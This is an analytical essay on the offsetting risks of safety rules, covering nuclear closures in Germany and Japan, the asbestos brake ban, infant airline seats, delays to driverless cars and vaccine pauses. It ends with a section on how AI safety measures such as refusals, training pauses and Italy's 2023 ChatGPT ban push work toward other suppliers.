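The larger pollution estimates need to be reduced before they are added to the deaths from lower electricity use, because otherwise some electricity is counted twice. The figure of about 5,200 deaths assumes that working reactors would have displaced 250 TWh of coal and gas power a year. But He and Tanaka estimate that Japan was using 84 TWh a year less than it otherwise would have. With the reactors running, some of their output would have gone to the homes and businesses that were cutting back, leaving about 166 TWh to displace fossil fuels. Reducing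 the 5,200 by a third, to about 3,500, corrects for this.

The heat and cold estimates could also include some pollution deaths, since the regions that lost the most nuclear power burned more fuel. This problem seems small, because Neidell and colleagues' result hardly changed when they controlled for measured air pollution. In regions with higher electricity-saving targets, He and Tanaka found no clear rise in pollution, although their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a rise of a few percent.

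Adding Neidell and colleagues' estimate of deaths to He and Tanaka's would count some deaths twice, because the larger estimate already includes people who used less electricity in response to its price.

| Source of deaths in Japan | Estimated deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Extra coal and gas (Kharecha and Sato) | about 330 |
| Cold, because of higher prices (Neidell and colleagues) | about 1,140 |
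| Heat and cold, from all electricity saving (He and Tanaka) | 7,710 |

The estimate of 7,710 deaths implies about 92 for every TWh saved, nearly eight times Kharecha and Sato's figure for a TWh of Japanese coal power. Cooling old people's homes may well prevent far more deaths per TWh than the average use of electricity, but much of the 84 TWh saved must have come from lights, offices and factories, where saving power causes very few deaths. That is another reason to suspect that 7,710 is too high.

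Even by the lower estimates, going without electricity was at least as deadly as the air pollution from burning extra coal and gas. If higher prices caused no deaths in Sapporo, Neidell and colleagues' method would still give roughly 400 to 600 deaths a year across Japan, compared with about 330 from the pollution.

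## What the death counts leave out

The estimates for Germany and Japan count people who died because reactors stopped. They do not subtract anyone the closures saved from a nuclear accident, although preventing accidents was the main reason for closing the reactors. That benefit depends on how often bad accidents happen and how many people they kill.

### What Fukushima cost in lives

Ten Hoeve and Jacobson (2012), in *Worldwide health effects of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident*, used a global atmospheric model to estimate people's radiation doses. Assuming that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose, they projected 130 eventual deaths, with a range of 15 to 1,100. Beyea, Lyman and von Hippel (2013), in *Accounting for long-term doses in "worldwide health effects of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident"*, thought 130 was too low because it leaves out the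 radioactive caesium that stays in the environment for decades, which usually causes most of the later cancers.

The UN's scientific committee on radiation reached the milder conclusion that nobody had documented any harm to residents' health directly from radiation, and that future cancers would probably be too few to detect (UN Information Service, 2021). Kataoka called this a unilateral assessment in *UNSCEAR 2020 Annual Report*, an article for the anti-nuclear Citizens' Nuclear Information Center. But the committee's view is compatible with the projection of 130 deaths, because about 380,000 people die of cancer in Japan each year and even 1,100 extra deaths spread over decades would not show up in the statistics. If very small doses do no harm, the true number could also be close to zero.

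The evacuation killed more people than the radiation is likely to. *Global health impacts of the Fukushima nuclear disaster calculated* (2012) gives roughly 600 evacuation deaths. The official count for Fukushima prefecture has since grown to about 2,300, though some of those people had lost their homes to the earthquake or the tsunami. Most of those who died were old. The evacuation was a safety measure that created its own risk, and a better plan for moving hospital patients might have prevented some of the deaths.

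That puts the toll at about 730 with the early count of evacuation deaths and about 2,400 with the later one. The physicist Burton Richter, quoted in the Royal Society of Chemistry's *Thousands still at risk of death according to first estimate of Fukushima*, judged that the plant's electricity had done much less damage to health than coal and somewhat less than gas, even including the accident. The plant generated roughly 900 TWh in its lifetime, so 730 deaths is about 0.8 per TWh, almost the same as Kharecha and Sato's 0.77 for Japanese gas. The later count gives 2.7 per TWh, well above their figure for gas but less than a quarter of the one for coal.

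Neidell and colleagues compare the 130 radiation deaths with the 4,500 deaths they attribute to higher electricity prices across Japan, and conclude that the price rises killed more people than the accident. That comparison omits the evacuation. It also wrongly weighs the closures against the Fukushima accident, which had already happened. Closing the undamaged reactors could only prevent future accidents, so the benefit depends on how likely those were.

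### How deadly the next accident would have to be

Suppose that closing N reactors causes D extra deaths a year, and that each reactor had a chance p of a severe accident in any year. The closures prevent N × p accidents a year on average, so they break even on deaths if each accident would have killed

**Break-even accident toll = D / (N × p)**

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Four of them released large amounts of radiation in severe accidents, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, or one per 5,000 reactor-years. At that rate, Germany's 17 reactors would have 17 / 5,000, or 0.0034, such accidents a year, which is one in about 300 years. If closing the reactors caused 300 pollution deaths a year, an accident would have had to kill 300 / 0.0034, or about 88,000 people, to justify the closures.

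| Chance of a severe accident per reactor-year | Closures cause 100 deaths a year | Closures cause 300 deaths a year | Closures cause 1,000 deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 59,000 | 176,000 | 588,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 29,000 | 88,000 | 294,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,900 | 18,000 | 59,000 |

The right-hand columns roughly cover the estimates for the 2010s, and the 100 is a guess at the death toll now that Germany burns much less coal. The table makes the closures look better than it should, because it divides by all 17 reactors when only eight stopped in 2011. Dividing by eight would roughly double every figure.

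Most published projections of Chernobyl's eventual toll fall between about 4,000 and 60,000 deaths. So at the historical accident rate, even a second Chernobyl would not have justified the closures of the 2010s in lives saved. The answer is less clear for a reactor closing today, because if closures now cause about 100 deaths a year, an accident at the upper end of that range would be enough to justify them.

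A German accident could also be worse than Fukushima. Ten Hoeve and Jacobson simulated the same release at the Diablo Canyon plant in California and found about 25% more deaths, even though the population density there is only a quarter of Fukushima's. The difference was due to the weather, since the wind at Fukushima carried most of the radiation out over the Pacific. But 88,000 deaths would be more than 35 times Fukushima's toll, and weather alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

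Nobody can point to an accident that the German closures prevented, but that is weak evidence against the closures. If all 17 reactors had kept running and together averaged one accident every 300 years, they would have had a 96% chance of getting from 2011 to 2023 without one.

Germany's reactors ran for roughly 800 reactor-years without a severe accident, but that record does not settle the question either. As a rule of thumb, after n trials with no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, which here is about 1 in 270 per reactor-year. At that rate, an accident that killed 4,700 people would justify closures that cause 300 deaths a year. The case against the closures has to rely on the worldwide record, which covers 25 times as many reactor-years.

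That record may overstate the risk in Germany, because Chernobyl's reactor had no proper containment building and Fukushima stood on a coast exposed to tsunamis, while no German plant had either problem. But four damaged reactors is a small sample, and the record is a poor guide to the risk of sabotage or war. This uncertainty strengthens the case for closure. If there is a 10% chance that the true rate is ten times higher than 1 in 5,000, the average rate is 1.9 times as high, and the break-even toll drops from 88,000 to about 46,000.

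Deaths are also a poor measure of the harm from a nuclear accident, which forces people out of their homes and makes land unusable. Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost of the closures at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Dividing that by 0.0034 expected accidents a year gives a break-even cost of €0.9 trillion to €2.4 trillion per accident. The Japanese government puts the cost of Fukushima, mainly compensation, clean-up and dismantling, at about ¥23 trillion, or around €150 billion. For the closures to break even, a German accident would have had to be 6 to 16 times as costly as Fukushima, compared with 37 times or more when only deaths count. Including these other costs strengthens the case for closure a good deal, but not enough to justify it unless accidents are much more likely than they have been.

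Supporters of closure sometimes answer that such calculations miss the point of the precautionary principle, which the European Commission said in 2000 allows protective measures before "the reality and seriousness" of a risk are clear. Neidell and colleagues object that this kind of precaution considers only the risk of the thing it stops, though whatever replaces it may be risky too. Their objection is fair, but their own comparison leaves out a real drawback of keeping reactors open, the possibility of an unlikely accident with a very uncertain toll.

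### Do analysts look only for the harm?

A rule can also have benefits that nobody intended. Rascoff and Revesz (2002), in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, argued that analysts find offsetting risks because they look for them, but rarely look for side benefits. For example, American limits on carbon monoxide from car exhausts were meant to clean the air, but they also greatly reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Policies that cut greenhouse gases also reduce ordinary air pollution.

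Rascoff and Revesz blamed the history of weighing one risk against another. The practice became popular during two campaigns against regulation, one under President Reagan and the other after Republicans won Congress in 1994. It also offered a way around laws that barred agencies from considering costs. In 1992 the White House budget office held up a worker-safety rule, arguing that its cost would reduce workers' incomes and so make them less healthy. The office backed down after Senator Edward Kennedy called this "Alice in Wonderland economics".

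Judges have also considered a rule's side harms without mentioning its side benefits. In one opinion, a federal appeals court told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that before limiting ground-level ozone, it must consider whether that ozone protects people from skin cancer and cataracts by blocking ultraviolet light. In another, Justice Stephen Breyer endorsed that reasoning at the Supreme Court in 2001.

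Graham and Wiener, who gave the method its modern form, expected side benefits to be rarer than offsetting risks. They argued that organised groups lobby officials to move dangers onto people who have no voice in the decision, while no similar pressure produces accidental benefits. In their account, an official who noticed such a benefit would either ask the people who gained for their support or narrow the rule so that they no longer benefited without giving anything in return.

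Rascoff and Revesz replied that this could at most explain offsetting risks that fall on different people from the original risk, which are only two of the four types Graham and Wiener describe. Groups on opposite sides usually fight over a rule, so the people it would harm are often represented. A group that wants a rule also has good reason to advertise its side benefits, because the people who gain may become allies. Officials often could not remove a side benefit even if they tried. For example, a limit on sulphur dioxide that also reduces greenhouse gases will do so whether or not anyone has paid for that benefit.

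Rascoff and Revesz have the stronger argument, but the dispute matters less for any particular rule than it seems to, because an analyst can look for both side harms and side benefits. For infant seats, the obvious side benefit is protection in turbulence, which would have to prevent dozens of deaths a decade to change the result. For the German nuclear closures, the main candidate is faster growth of wind and solar power, which would have had to be implausibly large to do the same.

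Graham had a chance to act on the criticism when he became head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations in 2001. In 2003 the office issued Circular A-4, the government's guide to cost-benefit analysis, which directs agencies to consider both side benefits and offsetting risks. Revesz later ran the same office under President Biden, and it published a new version in 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts that the Trump administration withdrew that version in early 2025 and brought back the 2003 one. Cordes (2026), who had reviewed the 2023 draft for the government, also describes the withdrawal. The two sides have moved closer since 2002. In *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, Graham and Noe (2026) agree with Revesz that cost-benefit analysis does not inherently favor or oppose regulation.

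In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, which in practice removed the biggest side benefit from American analyses. The agency said its earlier figures had given the public "false precision and confidence", according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). Business groups had long complained that the agency used particle benefits to justify limits on other pollutants, such as mercury and lead, as the law firm Bracewell (2026) notes. The EPA told Good Morning America that it would still consider lives saved and would return to dollar values once it trusted the modelling.

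Uncertainty is a poor reason for using zero, since nobody thinks zero is the most likely value. In Planet Detroit, Viscusi, who has argued for decades that regulators should count offsetting risks, called the change "unprecedented". Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (November 2026) estimates that repealing the climate standards for cars and power plants will cost Americans about $780 billion through dirtier air, on top of the lost climate benefits.

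An agency that gives particles no dollar value would count neither the side benefit of fewer particles when a climate rule closes a coal plant nor the offsetting risk of more particles when a safety rule closes a reactor and coal replaces it. A nuclear shutdown like Germany's would therefore look much less harmful than it was.

### The asbestos ban

American courts had already shown how much an offsetting risk can matter. In 1989 the EPA banned nearly all asbestos products under the Toxic Substances Control Act, and manufacturers sued. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), holding that the agency had not shown its ban was the least burdensome adequate rule. The judges also objected to the cost. By the EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would save three lives over 13 years at $43 million to $76 million each.

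Brakes accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths that the EPA expected to prevent, or about 102 lives after discounting. The judges thought this part of the ban was the best supported, and wrote that they would have been tempted to uphold it if the manufacturers had disputed only the numbers. But a study that the EPA had commissioned from mechanical engineers found that many replacement materials were not ready and might not be safe. The agency had not estimated how many people would die in crashes because of worse brakes. It had also refused to weigh the cancer risk from substitute fibres, although several of its own witnesses conceded that there was one. The court objected that "a death is a death", whether asbestos or a substitute causes it.

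Saving 102 lives over 13 years is about 8 a year, and more than 40,000 people a year were dying on American roads. If non-asbestos brakes raised road deaths by just 0.02%, they would cancel the gain. Discounting lowers the number of lives saved, so the true threshold is somewhat higher, but it is still far too small for any study of crashes to detect. The court therefore had good reason to worry about brakes, but a regulator could never have proved that the new ones were safe enough.

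The court required the EPA to respond to a substitute's dangers only once an interested party produced credible evidence of them. Rascoff and Revesz's complaint about the courts applies here, since people who sue to stop a rule have no reason to bring evidence of its side benefits. But the judges also criticised the EPA for counting too few of the intended benefits. It had stopped counting after 13 years, although a worker aged 20 would have faced asbestos for more than 30 years after that. It had then tried to use the uncounted benefits as a major reason for the ban.

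The ruling also did lasting damage, because the EPA never again tried to ban a chemical under the same powers and the law came to seem ineffective (Rothschild, 2024). Congress rewrote the law in 2016, and the EPA banned the last type of asbestos still in use in 2024. A court that makes regulators account for offsetting risks can prevent a harmful rule, but it can also discourage them from making good ones.

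### Changing the rule instead of dropping it

The judges in the asbestos case saw that only one part of the ban created the danger. Most new cars already had disc brakes designed to work without asbestos, and banning it there looked reasonable to them. The danger came from banning it in replacement brakes for older cars, because engineers had designed those cars' braking systems around asbestos. A ban limited to new cars would have kept part of the benefit, and the older cars would have disappeared from the roads anyway.

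For the infant-seat rule to break even, a discount would have to cover almost the entire fare for the baby. In the FAA's 2011 calculation, a full fare for the baby raises a family's cost by 45% and diverts 14.2% of families, while the rule breaks even at 0.2%. If diversion rises in proportion to the fare, the baby's ticket could cost at most 1.4% of an adult's, or about $3 when an adult pays $200. With the corrected break-even of just under 0.4%, the limit is about $5.

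Making the seats free for families does not remove the cost either. If airlines recovered it from all passengers, fares would rise by about 1%, because lap babies make up about 1% of travellers. By the same proportional reasoning, about 0.3% of 7.9 billion passengers, or 25 million, would switch to the roads over ten years. The original rule would also divert about 25 million paying passengers, in 11.3 million families. Unless travellers ignore very small price rises, this weakens the FAA's reason for rarely counting diversion, which is that all passengers share the cost of most safety rules.

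Letting a baby use an empty seat costs an airline almost nothing, and a 150-seat plane that is 83% full has about 25 of them. A rule could require airlines to let parents strap a child restraint into an empty seat at no charge, and let the baby ride on a lap when the flight is full. Few families would pay more, so hardly any would drive instead. The rule would not help babies on full flights, and airlines would lose some sales to cautious parents who now buy their babies a seat. Congress would probably have to pass the rule as a law, because the FAA cannot make airlines give seats away.

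Another approach is to keep the rule and regulate the substitute as well. American regulators did something like this after passenger airbags killed children. They kept the airbags but let carmakers fit less powerful ones and urged parents to put children in the back seat. The EPA hoped for something similar when it banned asbestos brakes, expecting the federal road-safety agency to regulate the non-asbestos kind. The Fifth Circuit would not accept a rule that did not yet exist as a justification for the ban, particularly since the problem might be the technology rather than the lack of a standard. For this approach to work, the second rule has to take effect by the time people start switching.

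A measure that makes the substitute safer also has to be strong enough to offset the added risk. With a full fare and the FAA's diversion rates, driving would have to become roughly 70 times safer for the infant-seat rule to break even, or 40 times with the corrected numbers. No road-safety law can do that, so the added driving risk is a reason to drop the full-fare version of the rule. Safe replacement brakes were a realistic goal, so the risk from substitute brakes was a reason to narrow the ban or delay part of it until a brake standard was ready.

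Coal lies between the two. The best pollution controls would cut the projected deaths from German coal plants by about two-thirds. But those controls are worth fitting whether or not any reactor closes, so they cannot count as a benefit of closing one. A fair comparison assumes clean coal plants whether the reactors close or stay open. If the closures caused 300 to 1,000 deaths a year with existing controls, they would still cause about 100 to 350 with the best ones. A repeat of Fukushima every 300 years would average about 8 deaths a year.

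Germany could have closed its coal plants before its reactors, since its law allows coal plants to run until 2038. Keeping all 17 reactors open for ten more years while coal plants closed would have carried about a 3.4% chance of a severe accident at the historical rate. If such an accident had Fukushima's toll of 2,400, the expected toll would be about 80 deaths, compared with 3,000 to 10,000 from a decade of the extra pollution caused by closing the reactors first.

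## Rules that delay a safer technology

Closing a reactor takes away a safer technology that people already have, and a rule that delays a safer technology can do similar harm. As with a medicine awaiting approval, nobody leaves the regulated activity, so the diversion rate is zero, but people use the older, more dangerous technology for longer.

The delay cost is the benefit lost because the technology arrives later:

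**Delay cost = (yearly harm the technology would remove × years of delay) − harm the delay prevents**

The last term covers the accidents an early version would have caused, including those from flaws that developers fix during the wait.

Nearly 40,000 people died on American roads in 2024, according to the Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026). If driverless cars eventually cover 80% of the miles and cause 90% fewer deaths per mile, they would prevent 40,000 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 28,800 deaths a year. Postponing their launch by one year would eventually lead to about 28,800 more deaths, equal to a full year of that benefit. Few of these deaths would occur in the first year, when hardly anybody would have owned a driverless car, but adoption takes decades and every later stage would also come a year late.

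A delay does less harm if people adopt the technology faster after a late launch, and no harm if something other than the rule is holding the technology back. For example, if driverless cars would be too expensive to sell before 2030, a ban until 2028 does no harm.

### How good a driverless car should be before release

Kalra and Groves (2017), of the American research institute RAND, describe a simple model for estimating the harm from such a delay in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. For each future year, the model estimates road deaths with and without driverless cars. The user supplies the assumptions about how fast traffic grows, how safe ordinary cars become, when driverless cars arrive and how widely they spread. The user also chooses how safe driverless cars are at first and later, whether they make people travel more, and whether cars already on the road can be upgraded.

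RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves ran. In one, Americans can buy driverless cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars are about 90% safer by 2035, cover 80% of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which don't arrive until 2040. Buyers trust them more, so they reach 80% of miles in 30 years instead of 40, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. The difference is 520,000 lives, or 26,000 for each year of the 20-year delay.

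Early release saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios. Kalra's husband was then president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up he had co-founded, though RAND states that he had no influence on the work.

The result depends heavily on the 20-year wait, which is very long. The table shows the two scenarios recalculated with straight-line adoption and improvement, scaled so that the first row matches RAND's 1.1 million. This method gives 570,000 for the 2040 launch, close to RAND's 580,000, so it should be good enough to test shorter waits.

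| Launch | Safety at launch, compared with human drivers | Years to reach 80% of miles | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10% safer, 90% by 2035 | 40 | 1.1 million |
| 2025 | 90% safer | 30 | 1.13 million |
| 2025 | 90% safer | 40 | 940,000 |
| 2030 | 90% safer | 30 | 940,000 |
| 2040 | 90% safer | 30 | 570,000 |

If adoption speeds up, waiting for better cars causes no additional deaths until the wait reaches nearly six years. Otherwise, even a five-year wait causes about 160,000.

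The short wait also requires developers to make cars 90% safer in five years without selling any. Kalra and Groves's report, *The Enemy of Good*, calls rapid improvement without widespread use implausible, because driverless cars learn mostly from miles on real roads. The case for early release depends mostly on that assumption. A car that is only 10% safer saves almost nobody in its first years, so the gain has to come from learning faster and starting adoption sooner.

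### What driverless taxis have shown so far

The 2020 launch never happened, and driverless cars arrived instead as taxis. The best data come from Waymo, the largest American operator, which is owned by Google's parent company. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone (about 3, compared with an expected 58).

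Waymo produced this comparison itself, but federal law requires it to report the crashes, it publishes the underlying data, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Its crash count includes crashes that were the other driver's fault. The human figures come from police reports, which miss some crashes, so the comparison may if anything understate the human crash rate. However, the human figures exclude freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The figures also include drunk drivers and old cars, so the result does not show how a driverless taxi compares with a sober person in a new car.

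The data are of little use for estimating deaths, which Waymo does not report separately. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so 40,000 deaths a year is 12.5 per billion miles. At that rate, human drivers would have caused about 3.4 deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo counts each vehicle in a crash separately, which could raise the expected number to about 6. Cars half as deadly as human drivers would then have been involved in two or three deaths, and cars 90% safer in fewer than one. A single death would be consistent with either. Human drivers would take about 1.6 billion miles to cause 20 deaths, so a reliable figure will require far more driving.

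Waymo's cars became much safer than human drivers on city streets while covering less than a hundredth of one percent of the miles Americans drive in a year. This weakens RAND's argument for selling mediocre cars in large numbers so that they can improve, at least for city driving. Reaching that level still took years, as Google had started the project in 2009. The record strengthens RAND's argument against delay. Now that such cars exist, a rule that keeps them off the road does more harm than it would have done in 2017, because there is much less left to gain by waiting.

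### Reactors that countries never built

The delay that followed the 1986 Chernobyl accident was much longer. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary draft, covers the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. It estimates that growth in operating reactors fell after the accident by 0.3 to 0.7 reactors per country per year, and by more in democracies, which had most of the reactors. Makarin, Qian and Wang multiply the lowest of these estimates by 34 countries and 38 years to get 389 missing plants.

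Makarin, Qian and Wang estimate the health effect using satellite measurements of particles in the air from 2001 to 2020. Pollution fell in the nearest city after a nuclear plant opened. They convert that fall into life expectancy and estimate that each plant saves about 816,000 years of life. By this estimate, the absence of 389 plants has led to 318 million years of life lost since 1986, though they warn that this number "should not be interpreted literally".

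That estimate looks far too high. A one-gigawatt reactor that replaces coal prevents about 230 deaths a year at the world-average rate given earlier. If each death takes away ten years of life, the reactor saves about 87,000 years of life over 38 years, less than a ninth of the estimate. Part of the gap probably arises because the calculation multiplies the number of missing reactors by the effect of a whole plant, which often has several reactors.

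If the 389 missing reactors had opened at a steady pace over the 38 years, they would have run for about 7,400 reactor-years. The coal figure then gives about 1.7 million deaths from pollution, or 17 million lost years of life. At the historical rate, the reactors would also have had about 1.5 severe accidents. Even at 60,000 deaths each, the top of the range for Chernobyl, those would have killed about 90,000 people. So if coal filled the gap, the delay still caused about 1.6 million deaths on net. If gas did, pollution caused only about 44,000 deaths, and the delay might have saved lives.

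It is also doubtful that Chernobyl caused the whole slowdown. Every country learned of the accident at the same time, so the estimate compares the years before and after it, when other things changed too. Makarin and colleagues report that American regulators take six to seven years just to approve a plant. Reactors due to open in the late 1980s must therefore have been planned well before the accident, so a fall in new orders cannot explain an immediate drop in openings. An earlier version of the paper, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributes the drop to longer construction delays in democracies, which could explain part of it.

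Safety rules were only one cause of those delays. Makarin and colleagues argue that fossil-fuel interests exploited public fear, and they find that American fossil-fuel companies gave more to politicians after the accident. But they also describe regulators changing requirements during construction, which raised costs and led some owners to abandon their projects.

The slowdown also kept old reactors running, because a country that stops building reactors but still needs the power keeps the ones it has. Compared with other countries, the average reactor in a democracy became almost four years older after Chernobyl, and its predicted accident risk rose by about a quarter of the average level. That prediction uses only a reactor's age and design generation, so it ignores any upgrades. Still, newer designs are much less likely to suffer core damage.

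### The week without a vaccine

Even a short delay can also cause deaths. In March 2021 several people who had received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine developed blood clots. Seventeen European Union countries had suspended the vaccine by March 16, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. Two days later the European Medicines Agency, which regulates medicines for the EU, concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. Most countries resumed after about a week, but Denmark and Norway did not.

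The concern was reasonable, because German officials had found seven cases of a rare clot in the brain among 1.6 million vaccinated people, more than they would normally expect. In April the EMA listed unusual clots as a very rare side effect, after 86 reports among about 25 million people. *Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic* (Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2022) recounts these events.

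Faranda, Alberti and colleagues (2021), in *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2 and enhance mortality from COVID-19*, estimated the harm from the suspensions with a standard epidemic model, which moves people between four groups: those who can catch the virus, those who have caught it but aren't yet infectious, the infectious, and the immune. They assumed 100,000 vaccinations a day, each with a 59% chance of giving immunity, and simulated the epidemic for 500 days.

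In the model, a seven-day stop in vaccination caused about 790 extra deaths in Italy and 160 in France, where the epidemic was growing more slowly. Many of the victims would be people whom the unvaccinated later infected. The model implies that about 4% of infected people die, so Italy's 790 deaths correspond to roughly 20,000 extra infections. The real number of infections would be higher, because that death rate is too high for a whole population.

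Faranda and colleagues assumed a worst case of six clots per million vaccinations, all fatal and all caused by the vaccine. That gives about 300 deaths over 500 days of vaccination, but a week's pause would prevent only about four, the number expected from 700,000 vaccinations. For the Italian pause to prevent as many deaths as it caused, the vaccine would have had to kill about one recipient in 900, compared with one in 167,000 in the worst case.

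The researchers acknowledge that these estimates are rough. Their model leaves out the other vaccines, so pausing one stops the whole campaign. If AstraZeneca supplied only a fifth of the doses, deaths from the pause and from the clots would both be about a fifth as high, and the comparison would hardly change. It would change if clinics gave people another vaccine instead or caught up quickly. In the model, doubling the pace of vaccination for a week after the pause cut the extra deaths by about half.

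The number of deaths caused by a pause also depends on who has to wait. Pugh and colleagues cite a death rate of 0.3% among infected, unvaccinated people aged 55 to 59, compared with 8.3% among those over 80. At the same infection rate, delaying vaccination for people over 80 therefore causes about 28 times as many deaths per person as delaying it for people aged 55 to 59.

Supporters of suspending the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine argued that people would trust and accept vaccines more readily if they saw regulators react to every warning. Critics feared that a suspension would make people think the vaccine was dangerous. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared 19 European countries that paused with 9 that did not. Over the next several weeks, the share of adults with a first dose was 0.52 percentage points lower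 than expected in the countries that paused, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

That result doesn't settle the argument, because the study could easily have missed an effect that mattered. The reported probability implies a margin of error of about six points either way. A week's pause in Italy delayed doses for 700,000 people, or about 1.4% of adults, so a 1.4-point loss or gain of trust would matter as much as those delays. People in the nine comparison countries had also heard the news from their neighbours, which would hide part of any effect.

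### When waiting pays

Regulators gain information from a pause only if they could not have learned the same thing while continuing. Britain kept using the AstraZeneca vaccine, and those vaccinations provided the evidence for its decision in April to offer people under 30 a different one. *A Quantitative Benefit–Risk Analysis of ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccine among People under 60* later estimated that, among people in their twenties in Italy, the vaccine would prevent only 0.7 COVID deaths for every death it caused (range 0.27 to 2.11). In most older groups, the benefits clearly outweighed the risks. These results support restricting the vaccine by age, and a general suspension would have delayed the data behind them.

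Developers of driverless cars learn about rare crashes mainly by driving the cars. Releasing them as taxis in a few cities provides that information while exposing few people to an unproven car. A limited release is often better than either a ban or general sale, though it takes longer than general sale to show how the cars affect deaths.

Waiting is more valuable when a mistake can't be undone. A government can stop a vaccination campaign in a day, and a company that can upgrade cars it has already sold can correct a flaw across the whole fleet. A reactor accident can make land unusable for decades, so more testing before the first reactor starts makes sense. But the delay still has to prevent more harm than it causes. If coal replaced the missing reactors, avoiding the 1.5 accidents expected among them prevented far less harm than the coal caused.

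An early accident can also set a technology back by years. Kalra told RAND that a backlash after one crash could stop the self-driving car industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the cars should probably be released when their safety was somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver's and nearly perfect.

That risk can be compared directly with the harm of waiting, because a year of delay does the same harm whether a rule or a backlash causes it. If an accident would set the technology back ten years, waiting one year is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of that accident by at least 10 percentage points, leaving aside the accident's own victims. If the setback would be five years, the chance must fall by at least 20 points. So far, driverless cars have suffered a smaller setback than Kalra feared. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary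 of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permit and General Motors later stopped funding the service, but Waymo kept expanding.

Chernobyl is the strongest case for caution of this kind. If the accident caused the whole slowdown, and coal filled the gap, its aftermath killed about 1.7 million people. Shutting down the world's 363 reactors for a year in 1985 and burning coal instead would have caused about 83,000 deaths. The shutdown would have been worthwhile if it had a 5% chance of preventing the accident. If Chernobyl caused only a tenth of the slowdown, the chance would have had to be about 50%. Fixing the flawed Soviet design that exploded, as engineers did at the remaining reactors of that type after the accident, would have done much less harm than a shutdown.

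## Where AI work goes when a safety measure restricts it

AI users usually have several suppliers to choose from, whereas people waiting for a vaccine or a driverless car often had no other supplier and carried on with what they had. A programmer whose chatbot won't answer can open another within seconds, and when a company stops training its next model, its rivals can keep training theirs. Leakage is the share of an activity that moves to people, firms or countries the rule does not bind.

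The table sorts safety measures by how they affect useful work. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run or alter it.

| Measure | Effect on useful work | Where the work can go |
|---|---|---|
| Testing alongside development | Very little, if the testers keep up | Almost nowhere |
| Pause in training | Delays the next model and whatever people would build on it | Rivals, or other research in the same company |
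| Restricted release | Keeps a finished model from most customers | Older models, or a rival's once it catches up |
| Refusals | Block some requests, including harmless ones | Another chatbot or an open-weight model |
| Ban | Cuts off everybody in one place | Tools that get round the ban, or other suppliers |

Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, favours "embedded evaluators", outside testers with roughly the same access as employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with them. The evaluators take up staff time, but the company can keep training models while they test, so customers have no reason to leave. Testing causes leakage mainly when a bad result leads to one of the other measures.

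### Other suppliers

Italy's block on ChatGPT is the nearest thing to an experiment on an AI ban. The country's data protection authority imposed it over privacy concerns on April 1, 2023, and lifted it late that month after OpenAI addressed them. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared 1,786 Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with 6,407 in Austria and France. In the first two working days of the ban, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to release a version of their software. After that the difference disappeared.

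The 50% figure is uncertain. Only 2.4% of these programmers released anything on a typical day, and the estimated drop was 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 2.2. The true fall could therefore be anything from a tenth to nine-tenths. Kreitmeir and Raschky also estimated eight effects for those two days, using four measures of activity for programmers with and without an organisation, and this was the only clear one.

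A year later Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with a larger study of more than 36,000 users, and the result changed. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, but a small drop in their routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two working days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty answers that took them a long time to spot. Models have improved a lot since, so losing one would presumably do more harm today, but a study of one week in 2023 cannot show how much.

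Some Italians looked for ways around the ban. Google searches about VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day, but the increase faded over the next three days. The number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. The 2024 paper describes this evidence as "tentative", and neither version measures how many people got back into ChatGPT or moved to a competitor. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard remained accessible, but Google did not open Bard to users in the European Union until that July. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, was a more realistic substitute.

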